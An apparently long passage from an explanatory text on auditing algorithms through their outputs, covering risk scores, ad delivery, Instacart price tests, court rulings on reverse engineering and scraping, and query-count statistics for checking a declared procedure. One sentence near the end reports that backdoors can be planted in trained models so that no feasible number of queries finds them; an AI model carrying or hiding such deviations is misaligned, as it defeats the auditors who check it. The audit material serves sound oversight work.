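Northpointe replied in the same journal. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues quote the company as saying that the guide gives a "clearly informal description" and that "appropriate variable transformations" are beyond the guide's scope. They took this to suggest that the software does transform age, as they had inferred. The company didn't publish the transformation, so the curve remains an estimate.

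Northpointe also said in its reply that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted criminal charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the lowest scores formed a somewhat clearer edge against criminal history too. Their earlier failure to find a clear pattern had therefore come at least partly from counting charges instead of arrests.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

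The Chicago police used an algorithm to score people on their risk of being involved in a shooting or murder, as either victim or offender. Upturn (2017) describes scores between 1 and 500 that the police recalculated every day. In 2017 the city published the scores of nearly 400,000 people, without their names. Unlike the COMPAS data, the file also included the algorithm's eight inputs, among them age at latest arrest, arrests for violent offences, and the number of times the person had been the victim of a shooting.

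Jeff Asher and Rob Arthur had both the inputs and the scores, so they could estimate the weights by regression for The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017). Age had the largest effect, with younger people scoring much higher. Being the victim of a shooting or an assault raised the score more than being arrested for a weapons offence. Gang membership, which officials often blamed for the violence, had only a small effect, and the police were dropping it from the newest version.

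The file was also large enough for an investigator to estimate the weights from half the people and test them on the other half. That would be a good test of the weights, but only for the version of the algorithm that produced the file's scores. A year earlier, WTTW's *Chicago Police Use Algorithm to Predict, Combat Violence* (2016) had quoted police records that listed violence among a person's "criminal associates" as something the algorithm also considered. None of the eight published inputs measures that. The police may have changed the algorithm, or the description may never have been accurate, and the scores alone can't show which.

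A particular score can look strange even when the weights are known. South Side Weekly described a teenager with the maximum score who had four drug-related arrests, none for violence, and had recently been beaten. The newspaper found 240 other people on the list who had gang affiliations, had recently been assaulted at least once, and had at least as many drug arrests, but he still stood out. The heavy weight on youth probably explains part of the difference.

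### Allstate's proposed prices in Maryland

Insurers in many US states must file their pricing plans with a regulator, and the filings are often public. In 2013 Allstate asked Maryland to approve new car insurance prices. It had a new estimate of each customer's risk, but proposed to move customers towards their new prices gradually, using a further calculation to set how far each person's price could change.

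The filing included records for about 93,000 customers. The Markup, a news organisation, and Consumer Reports analysed them in 2020 and found that the further calculation followed a fairly simple pattern. Customers who already paid more than about $1,900 for six months could face increases of up to 20%. Everyone else's price could rise by at most 5%, and no one's could fall by more than 0.5%.

Suppose the new risk estimate implied that two customers should each pay 30% more. One who paid $2,000 could be charged $2,400, while one who paid $1,000 would be charged at most $1,050. This comparison separates the further calculation from the estimate of risk, because both customers' risk-based prices rise by the same proportion. Without the risk-based prices in the filing, the investigators would have seen only that some customers' premiums were rising faster than others', which a difference in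 risk could easily explain.

Maryland rejected the plan, so the records show only what Allstate proposed to charge. The investigators sent the company their analysis and code before publication. Allstate replied with a short statement that its rating plans complied with state law, but didn't identify any specific error.

### Adverts on Google and Facebook

Before anyone sees an advert, the advertiser chooses a target audience, other advertisers bid for the same people, and the platform predicts who will respond. If men see the advert more often than women, any of these steps could be the cause.

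*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) studied Google's adverts with simulated users. A program opened fresh browsers, randomly set the sex in each one's Google advertising settings to male or female, and sent them all to websites about jobs. It used some of the browsers to find which adverts best distinguished the two groups, then tested the difference on the rest. Adverts for a coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times in the male group and 318 times in the female group.

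Random assignment made it very likely that the setting caused the difference. But the experiment couldn't show whether the coaching service had asked to reach men, Google's software had favoured them, or other advertisers had outbid the service to reach women.

Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought adverts on Facebook to narrow down why different adverts reached different audiences. They ran the adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and changed only the content. Adverts about bodybuilding reached audiences that were over 75% male on average, and adverts about cosmetics reached audiences that were over 90% female. The advertisers' targeting couldn't explain the difference, and both adverts faced the same competition for the same people.

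Users' reactions could still explain why an ad reaches more men than women, or the reverse. If men click on a bodybuilding picture more often, Facebook's system may learn from those clicks and show the picture to more men. To rule this out, the researchers took pictures stereotypically associated with men or women and made them 98% transparent. The pictures looked like blank white rectangles to people, but a computer could still read the faint differences between the pixels.

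Facebook delivered adverts with nearly invisible pictures to almost the same mix of men and women as adverts with the visible versions. The nearly invisible pictures all looked blank to users, so users' reactions to them couldn't have caused the skew. It had to come from Facebook's own software, which analysed the picture and predicted who would find it relevant. Clicks may still affect who sees ordinary adverts, and the experiment doesn't show how the software recognises a picture.

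Facebook reported the sex and location of the people who saw each advert, but not their race. To measure race, the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race. They built a target audience of white voters from some regions and black voters from others, so that each viewer's region indicated their race. They then repeated the experiment with the regions swapped, in case the regions themselves affected delivery.

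Facebook showed job adverts to different groups of people even when the adverts had identical target audiences. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 72% white and 90% male for timber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% black for taxi company jobs. Facebook responded that it opposed discrimination, had been examining its delivery system and was exploring further changes.

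Differences in who is qualified might explain the job results. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this by pairing jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differ. They advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where a larger share are women. Facebook showed the Domino's advert to a higher proportion of men than the Instacart advert. The two jobs need much the same qualifications, so a difference in qualifications is unlikely to explain the skew. The same kind of test on LinkedIn found no skew.

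### Instacart's price tests

To find out whether the grocery service Instacart showed different people different prices, an investigator needs many people to check the same item at the same moment. If one shopper sees eggs for $3.99 on Monday and another sees them for $4.79 on Tuesday, the shop may have raised the price for everyone.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes price tests that the think tank ran with Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025, volunteers joined video calls, selected the same shop and added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets at the same time. They photographed their screens and left without buying anything. Across five tests, 437 people sent in prices, and the investigators could use 193 of the submissions.

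They found that 74% of items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. At one shop in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average.

At a Target shop in Saint Paul, nearly every shopper also belonged to one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw identical prices for every item. A single price update during the call would have produced only two groups, before and after. Instacart also said, in a statement quoted by CBS (2025), that its prices "never change in real time". Both points suggest that the system was assigning shoppers to different sets of prices.

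In one of the five tests, all 14 usable participants were in the same conference room, about a mile from the shop. Their results looked like those of the online volunteers, so a shopper's location can't have been the only reason for the differences.

The investigators also checked whether age, race, sex, income or previous use of Instacart predicted a shopper's prices, and found only small differences that could have been due to chance. Instacart told them that it assigned shoppers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. The findings fit this account but test it only weakly. With about 39 usable shoppers per test, a group that made up 8% of them had only about three people. The investigators also had no shopping histories for the Safeway tests.

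One shopper had the cheapest basket overall but the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots. This supports the claim about product categories, because it would be odd if the system had simply labelled each person a high-price or low-price customer, but makes sense if it assigned people to groups separately for different sets of products. Three separate two-way splits, for example, would produce up to eight groups. Other schemes could produce a similar pattern. Investigators could distinguish them by predicting which combinations of prices should never occur under each scheme, then looking for those combinations in a new test.

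Some of the remaining evidence came from documents. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation to a United Nations working group, points out that patents belonging to Instacart and its pricing subsidiary Eversight mention customers' age, income and purchase history. Instacart said the patents are worded broadly to keep its options open. Patents describe what a company might do, so they give a reason to test for personal pricing but don't show that it happened. WTTW's *Instacart's AI Technology is Hiking Prices as Much as 20%* (2025) reports that an email exchange between Instacart and Costco, accidentally sent to Consumer Reports, confirmed that the tests were meant to measure how sensitive shoppers were to price.

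The presentation also contrasts Instacart's claim that most customers see the standard price with a finding that 92% of shoppers would have paid more than the lowest price. Both can be true, because the standard price need not be the lowest. In the Seattle test, for instance, 62% of shoppers saw a box of crackers priced at $4.89, the highest of the four prices.

Investigators couldn't tell from the displayed prices who had set them. Instacart said at first that its retail partners controlled prices, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it automatically collected Target's public prices and added its own charge, and that it had been testing how large that charge should be.

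In November 2025 the investigators checked the prices of two products at each of 15 retailers with 88 new volunteers. They found similar price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market. This confirmed that the differences extended beyond the shops they had first tested, but two products were too few to work out how the system assigned people to prices.

Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025. It told Consumer Reports that it would still let retailers and brands test promotions and discounts, according to *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* quotes Instacart's new promise that two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same shop will see the same prices.

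Outsiders can test this declared rule without reconstructing anything. Two simultaneous screenshots with different prices would show a departure, unless the difference came from a promotion. In the earlier tests, all the shoppers at a Washington Safeway saw ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. An investigator checking the new promise would therefore need to record the original price and any discount as well as the final price.

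## What have courts and regulators made of inference from outputs?

The volunteers who photographed Instacart's prices did only what an ordinary shopper could do. An investigator who creates fake accounts, sends millions of queries or ignores the terms of a licence may have to defend that in court. Courts have also had to decide how much outputs prove about the procedure behind them, and when an operator must reveal more.

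### Studying a program by running it

SAS Institute sells statistical software. Its customers write scripts for it in a language specific to SAS. A British company, World Programming, wrote a program that could run the same scripts and was meant, with a few minor exceptions, to give the same outputs for the same inputs. To find out how the SAS software behaved, World Programming bought copies of its learning edition, which was licensed only for non-production use.

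SAS sued in England, and the English court referred several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2012), the Court of Justice held that copyright in a program covers its code but not what the program does, the language its users write in, or the format of its data files. It reasoned that protecting functions would let companies monopolise ideas.

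They also held that a licensee may observe, study and test a program to work out the ideas behind it, while doing things the licence permits, such as loading and running it. The licence can't remove this right, even if the licensee is studying the program for a purpose the licence doesn't allow.

The ruling has limits. World Programming had not seen SAS's source code or decompiled the program, and the court warned that using any part of the code could infringe copyright. The right to study a program belongs to someone entitled to use a copy of it. It is less clear that this right covers a customer who only sends queries to a program on the operator's servers.

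SAS did better in the United States, where a federal judge in North Carolina ruled that World Programming had broken the licence's ban on reverse engineering, and a jury found that it had obtained the licence by fraud. The court tripled the damages to about $79 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in 2017. SAS's copyright claim over the program failed there too, in a separate case that ended on appeal in 2023. An investigator in the United States can therefore defeat a copyright claim and still owe large damages under a contract that EU law would partly override.

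### Breaking a website's terms to audit it

Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether job websites rank candidates differently by race, sex or age. They planned to post fictitious jobs, create profiles for fictitious candidates and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. They would label each post and profile as fictitious, but this would still break the sites' terms of service, which prohibited false information or fake accounts.

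The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. Researchers sued before starting their work, arguing that prosecuting them under it would violate their right to free speech. A senior Justice Department official said he didn't expect such a prosecution but wouldn't call it impossible.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To violate the act, a person has to get past an "authentication gate", such as a password check that establishes who may see the information. The researchers, Wilson and Mislove, would log in with accounts they created themselves and pay any fee a site charged. The judge read the act narrowly partly because terms of service are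 long, change often and go largely unread, so they don't give people fair warning of a crime, and partly because a broad reading would let every website owner write criminal law.

Because the plan wasn't a crime, the judge dismissed the case as moot and never ruled on free speech. The decision also doesn't protect researchers from civil claims, such as breach of contract. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), on Eric Goldman's blog, lists other questions the decision left open, including whether a website can withdraw permission by sending a researcher a letter telling them to stop. A trial court's reading doesn't bind other courts, although the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly a year later, in a case about a police officer who misused a database.

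### When many queries become a trade-secret claim

Trade-secret law generally allows reverse engineering, but it prohibits taking a secret by "improper means". Compulife, a Florida company, had an encrypted database of life insurance rates collected from insurers, including some unpublished rates. Anyone could get quotes from the database on the company's website, with no limit on the number. Competitors used a program to collect between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes and displayed them on their own websites, and Compulife's sales fell.

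Proskauer's *Wholesale Scraping of Public Data May Be Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2020) explains that, in a first appeal that year, the Eleventh Circuit said looking up quotes by hand would generally be legitimate, but using a bot to collect a large part of the database might not be. The whole collection could be secret even though no single quote was. After a second trial, *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024) upheld a finding that the competitors had used improper means. They had to pay about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages.

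The court compared the scraping to an older case in which people photographed a half-built chemical plant from an aeroplane to learn a secret process. The flight broke no law, but the court in that case still considered it an improper way to learn the secret. The Compulife court also stressed that scraping can be "perfectly legitimate" and mentioned journalism and academic research among its uses. Compulife's competitors had copied the order of its code to make their queries work, and they used the results to compete with it.

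The court didn't say how many queries are too many. Fourteen loan applications are far below Compulife's numbers, but the 8 million queries that Shen and colleagues used to copy a neural network are within their range. The competitors also took a collection of answers rather than the procedure that produced them, so a court might decide differently about an investigator who reconstructs a formula.

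A formula may not count as a trade secret if outsiders can easily work it out. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects only information that other people can't readily ascertain by proper means, which include reverse engineering. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide which side must prove whether information is readily ascertainable.

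Three senior engineers left Comet, which makes components for chip-making equipment, and took thousands of confidential files with them to XP Power. They delivered complete designs for new products in nine days. A jury awarded Comet $40 million, but the trial judge had told the jurors that XP had to prove that the secrets were readily ascertainable, meaning that someone could have obtained them "without significant difficulty, effort, or expense".

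The appeals court held that the federal act puts this burden on the owner of the secret. The jury had to decide what XP or others could have found out by lawful methods, and what XP actually did was irrelevant to that question. XP's expert had testified that anyone could measure the dimensions of similar products and that some of the concepts were in public patents. Comet replied that reverse engineering would not have revealed manufacturing variation, material properties or the reasons for its design choices. The two judges in the majority ordered a new trial because they thought a properly instructed jury had to resolve this dispute. The third judge agreed that the instruction was wrong, but thought Comet would probably have won anyway.

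Under California's own law, by contrast, the defendant has to prove that the information was readily ascertainable, and must also have obtained it that way.

The federal rule could matter for the extraction methods in earlier sections. Suppose a lender returns exact probabilities and sues a competitor for stealing its scoring formula. The lender would have to prove that outsiders couldn't readily have worked out the weights, and the competitor's expert could rebut this by recovering them with three queries. A decision tree that takes thousands of queries to extract would be a harder case. The court would also have to decide whether sending that many queries is a proper means, the question in *Compulife*.

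### A fall in release rates

*Velesaca v. Decker* concerned a decision that the law required officials to make separately for each person. When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it isn't obliged to detain, an officer is supposed to consider whether that person is dangerous or likely to abscond. From 2013, officers used a risk-assessment tool that recommended whether to release the person, set a bond (money paid as security), detain them or refer the decision to a supervisor.

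Two detainees sued ICE's New York office in 2020. They alleged that ICE had stopped the tool from recommending bond in 2015 and from recommending release in 2017. After that, it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. They also alleged that since mid-2017 the New York office had detained almost everyone it arrested, without considering individual cases.

Their statistical evidence came from ICE's records, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. David Hausman, a political scientist, compared decisions before and after early June 2017. Over the whole period before the change, officers released about 16% of people and set bond for a further 13%. Afterwards they released under 2% and set bond for four people. *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, also gives his figures for people the tool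 rated unlikely to abscond and unlikely to be dangerous.

| Decision for low-risk people | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Bond set | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

If officers had treated low-risk people as they did before June 2017, they would have released or offered bond to about 151 of the later 322. They did so for 12, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

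ICE denied that the policy existed. An official said that officers still reviewed each case, that most people they arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges, and that more people were missing hearings after their release. The convictions and charges would explain a fall in the overall release rate, but they don't explain well the fall among people whom ICE's own tool rated low-risk. The missed hearings might have made officers stricter with everyone, but officers who really weighed each case would probably still release more than 4% of the low-risk group.

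The complaint also said that immigration judges, who reviewed the detentions weeks or months later, released about 40% of detainees on bond. The judges may have had more evidence by then, so some disagreement was to be expected, but not this much.

Records of decisions can't show why officers made them. The officers could have been following a secret instruction or accepting the output of a tool that no longer recommended release, and either would have produced much the same numbers. The detainees didn't need to know which explanation was right, because the declared procedure was an individual assessment and either would depart from it.

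On 31 March 2020, the judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that courts issue before a final judgment when the plaintiffs are likely to win. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, the order required the New York office to return to its pre-June 2017 practice and assess each person individually. The statistics were only part of the evidence.

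After the order, the detainees' lawyers said an ICE official had revealed that the agency was still using the altered tool (ACLU, *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*). In 2025 they alleged that the office had released one person and offered bond to no one between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8% (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Reported*, 2025). Detention statistics like these helped to obtain the order, and they can also be used to check whether officials obey it.

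### Identical bugs

Coe's reconstruction of the Pentium's divider relied on errors that two independent designs would be unlikely to share. Autodesk made a similar argument against ZWCAD, a rival maker of design software. It claimed that ZWCAD must have copied large parts of its code, because ZWCAD's products had the same "idiosyncrasies and bugs" as Autodesk's.

A federal court in California refused to dismiss the trade-secret claims in 2015, according to an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq. At that stage, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case. The court therefore accepted that identical bugs can support an inference of copied code, but it didn't test whether the bugs were identical or whether there was another explanation.

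In the SAS case, the English court described a test in which someone has the SAS program output its data on which US states various zip codes belong to, then compares the data with official records. Where the SAS data are wrong, the person makes the new program give the same wrong answer. A competitor who wants customers' existing scripts to keep working has good reason to copy errors on purpose, and can do so without seeing any code.

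So an identical bug is better evidence of copied code if an outsider would have been unlikely to find it or would have had no reason to reproduce it. A wrong zip code that many customers' scripts rely on is weak evidence, but a crash that no customer would want and that happens only after a strange sequence of commands is much stronger.

### Proving what went into an AI model

In 2026, a federal judge dismissed AI company xAI's claims that its competitor OpenAI had misappropriated trade secrets through former xAI employees. xAI alleged that one of them had uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account and that another had copied code to his own device. The judge found no facts connecting OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged theft, and no allegation that OpenAI had received or used the material.

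The court never had to decide how xAI could have proved use. The article on Mondaq argues that proving use might have been even harder, because nobody outside OpenAI can see its training process and even the builders of large models can't fully explain how the models work. It quotes the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic admitting this.

Even with a better understanding of models, their outputs might not reveal a stolen training method. If a company stole a method that makes a model better at mathematics, the model's correct answers would look like those of any other good model, and better data or more computing power could explain the improvement equally well. Stolen code for running the training might affect only its cost and leave no trace in the answers.

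*WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a case about self-driving cars, shows how timing and hardware design can help support a claim of copying when nobody can compare the code. WeRide accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of taking its source code to a new company, AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after one of them left WeRide. WeRide's expert said AllRide could not have developed those abilities independently in that time. AllRide also mounted its radar at the front of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position.

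The judge granted WeRide a preliminary injunction. The car's driving was weak evidence because many different programs can drive well. The speed of development made independent work implausible, and the radar's position was a specific choice that fitted the stolen code. A plaintiff in a case about a language model would need similarly specific evidence, and evidence that the defendant had received the material.

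In the United States, a plaintiff usually gets access to the defendant's internal documents only after the judge accepts that the claim is plausible. This is a problem for the plaintiff if the best evidence of use is inside the defendant's systems.

### Secret scores in courts and schools

People subject to an algorithm's decision sometimes demand to see how it works because they have no practical way to test it. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin, and his pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score's accuracy without knowing how the software had calculated it.

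In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It said he could check the answers and criminal records that went into his COMPAS score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it limited how judges may use COMPAS. They can't use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and reports must warn them that the calculation is secret and that studies have raised questions about how the software treats minority defendants.

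A defendant who checks the inputs can catch a wrong birth date or someone else's conviction, but not an error in the calculation, because correct inputs and a score of 8 don't reveal whether the formula should have given 5. Rudin and colleagues later compared thousands of scores and still couldn't fully recover the formula. One judge in *Loomis* wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

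Teachers in Houston had more success with a similar argument. Their school district used software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. SAS Institute, the company that had sued World Programming, sold the software and kept its code secret. The district admitted that teachers couldn't independently verify their scores, and explained that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score.

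In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court held that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial, but it didn't order SAS to publish anything. The judge said that if a public body bases serious decisions on an algorithm too secret to allow a fair procedure, the remedy is to stop the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

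The courts' results are partly explained by how the scores were used. Wisconsin's court treated COMPAS as one consideration among several, whereas in Houston someone could lose a job because of a low score. Neither court found that the calculation was wrong. The Houston court decided only that the claim deserved a trial, so its ruling is weaker authority than people sometimes assume.

### A hidden step in a DNA program

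New York City's medical examiner wrote a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to analyse mixtures of several people's DNA, and used it in about 1,350 cases. The program calculated how many times more probable the evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture than if an unknown person had. It made this calculation at several locations in the DNA and multiplied the results.

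The laboratory had tested FST on hundreds of samples whose contributors it knew. In 2016, a federal judge ordered the laboratory to let a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, examine the source code. Adams found that, in some circumstances, the program discarded a location from the calculation without notifying the user. The laboratory's published description of the method didn't mention this step. ProPublica later persuaded the judge to make the code public.

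Suppose three locations give results of 10, 20 and 0.5. Multiplying all three gives 100. If the program discards the third location, which slightly favours the defendant, it reports 200. Discarding the second instead would give 5. Discarding a location could therefore help or harm a defendant, depending on the sample.

Tests on known samples mainly check whether real contributors get high numbers and other people get low ones. Both 100 and 200 would count as successes for a real contributor, so a program with the hidden step could pass as easily as one without it. A tester could find the step from outputs only by comparing the program's exact numbers with those from a reference implementation of the published method, on samples that trigger the step.

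The code review proved that FST departed from its declared method, but not that any particular conviction was wrong. The laboratory stood by the program's results. To find out how much the step mattered in a given case, someone would have to run the sample from that case through the program with and without the step.

### A right to an explanation, and powers to inspect

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a person subject to an automated decision ask directly for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In Austria, for example, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor.

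In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form she can understand. Sending her a complicated formula isn't enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company must show any information it claims is a trade secret to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't exclude all trade secrets from disclosure in advance.

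An explanation of this kind is a declaration about a single decision, and outsiders can test parts of it. If a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her with an income €2,000 higher, she can apply again after a pay rise. A refusal would suggest that the explanation was wrong, unless the lender's rule or something else about her had changed. An approval would confirm only that one prediction, which a substitute model learned from the lender's decisions might well have made too.

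The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators much greater access to the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms must state in their terms the main parameters their recommendation systems use, so they publish at least an outline of a declared algorithm. Regulators can require the largest services to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of these systems. During an investigation, the European Commission can also inspect a company's premises and order access to its databases and algorithms. Approved researchers can apply for data on risks to society, though not for general access to the code.

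Inspectors with these powers don't have to infer everything from what users see, which matters if a system can detect a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In January 2025 the Commission asked the social network X for internal documents about its recommendation system and any recent changes to it. It also ordered X to keep documents about future changes, and requested access to some of its technical interfaces so that investigators could study how posts spread. The Commission could then compare X's account of the system with what investigators found.

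## How many matching answers would show that the declared algorithm is running?

Few investigators can inspect a company's databases as the European Commission can, so most have to compare answers. Suppose an investigator sends the same inputs to the deployed system and to a reference implementation of the declared algorithm. Suppose also that the system treats test queries like any others, an assumption that a later section drops.

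A single mismatch refutes the declaration once the investigator has ruled out innocent causes. One such cause is randomness in the system, which repeating the query will usually reveal. A mismatch can also come from a mistake in the input, such as an angle in degrees where the system expects radians, or from using an old copy of the algorithm after the operator has openly updated it.

Unless the investigator tries every input, matches can only limit how often the two systems differ.

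### The limit from random queries

If the two systems give different answers on a share ε of inputs, their answers to n independent, randomly drawn inputs will all match with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The lender's learned substitute differed from the declared rule on one in 200 ordinary applicants, so the two would agree on all of 14 randomly drawn applicants 93% of the time. Reducing that probability to 5% would take 598 applicants.

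To find an upper limit on ε after n matches and no mismatches, we set (1 − ε)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so ε is about 3/n. The investigator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the systems differ on at most about 3/n of inputs. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

| Limit on the share of inputs that differ | Matches needed (95% confidence) | Wrong answers still possible in 10 million |
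|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 10 |

The number of matches needed doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so the same 30,000 would be enough for a system with a million possible inputs or a trillion. But rarer faults take many more matches to rule out. Random divisions on the faulty Pentium failed about once in 9 billion, so a tester would have needed about 27 billion of them for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

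For a system with internal states, each draw must be a whole sequence of inputs starting from a reset. With the login that locks after ten mistakes, the lock appears in one of every 2,048 random sequences of eleven attempts, so a tester would need about 6,100 sequences. The W-method's guarantee doesn't depend on a distribution, but it requires a limit on the number of states.

A confidence of 95% means that if the systems differed on more than 3/n of inputs, a run of n matches would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. This is different from a 95% chance that the declared algorithm is running. To calculate that chance, the investigator has to say what the alternatives are and how likely each one was beforehand. Suppose the lender's rule and its substitute seem equally likely at the start. After 14 matches on randomly chosen applicants, the probability of the substitute falls only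 from 50% to 48%, and after 598 it is about 5%. If the substitute differed on only one applicant in a million, 598 matches would leave its probability at practically 50%.

The limit also covers only the distribution the investigator sampled. If 50 of 30,000 queries time out and the investigator excludes them, the limit no longer covers inputs that cause timeouts. Likewise, a sample of ordinary applicants gives no limit for unusual ones.

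### Choosing queries that expose a substitute

An investigator who can guess which inputs a substitute would get wrong needs far fewer queries. Suppose 1% of applicants are close to one of the lender's thresholds and the substitute makes mistakes only on them. If the systems differ on 1 in 10,000 applicants overall, they differ on 1 in 100 of those near a threshold. So 300 random queries in that group would be about as likely to reveal a difference as 30,000 spread over everyone. In general, if a group contains a share q of all inputs and all the differences, the number of queries needed falls from 3/ε to 3q/ε.

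Inputs near thresholds are good first tests because a declared rule changes its answer at an exact number. A model estimates that number from examples on either side, so its estimate will usually be slightly off.

Rare combinations are useful because a model can miss a condition that seldom decides the outcome on its own, as the welfare-benefit networks did. To test for this, an investigator can start with a case that satisfies every condition in the declaration, then break one condition at a time.

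Inputs far outside the likely training data can also help. At an income of 50 billion, the lender's rule approves a debt of 19 billion and refuses one of 21 billion. A model trained on ordinary incomes might give both the same answer. But the operator may reject such applications as invalid, and then the investigator learns nothing about the rule.

Matches on hand-picked queries don't give a 3/n limit for ordinary inputs, because the investigator didn't draw the queries at random. They are evidence against the substitutes that would have failed on those queries. It therefore makes sense to send both random and hand-picked queries and report the results separately.

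Hand-picked queries also rely on a substitute algorithm making its mistakes in predictable places. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant deviations that no one can find with any feasible number of queries.

### ACAS Xu: a table and its imitation

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have openly replaced its decision table with neural networks, so it is a real example of a declared procedure and a learned imitation of it.

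The table describes an encounter with another aircraft (the intruder) by seven values, including the distance between the two aircraft, their speeds and the previous advice. Each encounter has a score for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the best score. If an encounter falls between entries, the system uses the nearest one.

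The full table of collision-avoidance advice takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a reduced version with 120 million entries needs more than 2 gigabytes, too much for existing certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a 2.4-megabyte network to imitate the reduced table. They compared the two at every entry and found different advice at 2.02% of them, or about 2.4 million. An outsider with a copy of the reduced table would have had a 95% chance of finding a difference by checking about 150 randomly chosen entries.

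The network's agreement with the table depended heavily on how it was trained. With a standard method, it gave the same advice as the table for only 72% to 74% of the entries that called for a turn. Training with a heavier penalty for errors that could change the advice raised agreement on those entries to between 90% and 94%.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the table led to a near collision 1.55 times in every 10,000 and the network 1.27 times. Julian and colleagues then updated the table and replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, which ran faster. In 10 million encounters, the rates were 1.47 for the new table and 1.45 for the final networks. But the two systems sometimes behaved differently. In one encounter the networks gave a warning seven seconds before the table did, and in another the two systems turned in opposite directions. An investigator who compared only near-collision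 rates would have had little reason to think the systems were different.

Some of the best test queries for ACAS Xu are pairs of encounters nearest to the same table entry. The table gives both encounters identical scores, while a network's scores usually change a little with any change in the input. If the scores are visible, two such encounters a few feet apart may be enough to rule out a plain table lookup.

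The table also applied a sharp penalty, lowering the score for "clear of conflict" by about 15 points or more if the aircraft had already been advised to turn and was on course to pass within 4,000 feet of the intruder. The early small networks blurred the edge of this penalty, so testing encounters on either side of it would have shown that they differed from the table. Julian and colleagues then removed the penalty from the training data and had the system apply it by formula afterwards. This made the networks more accurate, but it also made that test less useful.

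### Agreement where the aircraft has to turn

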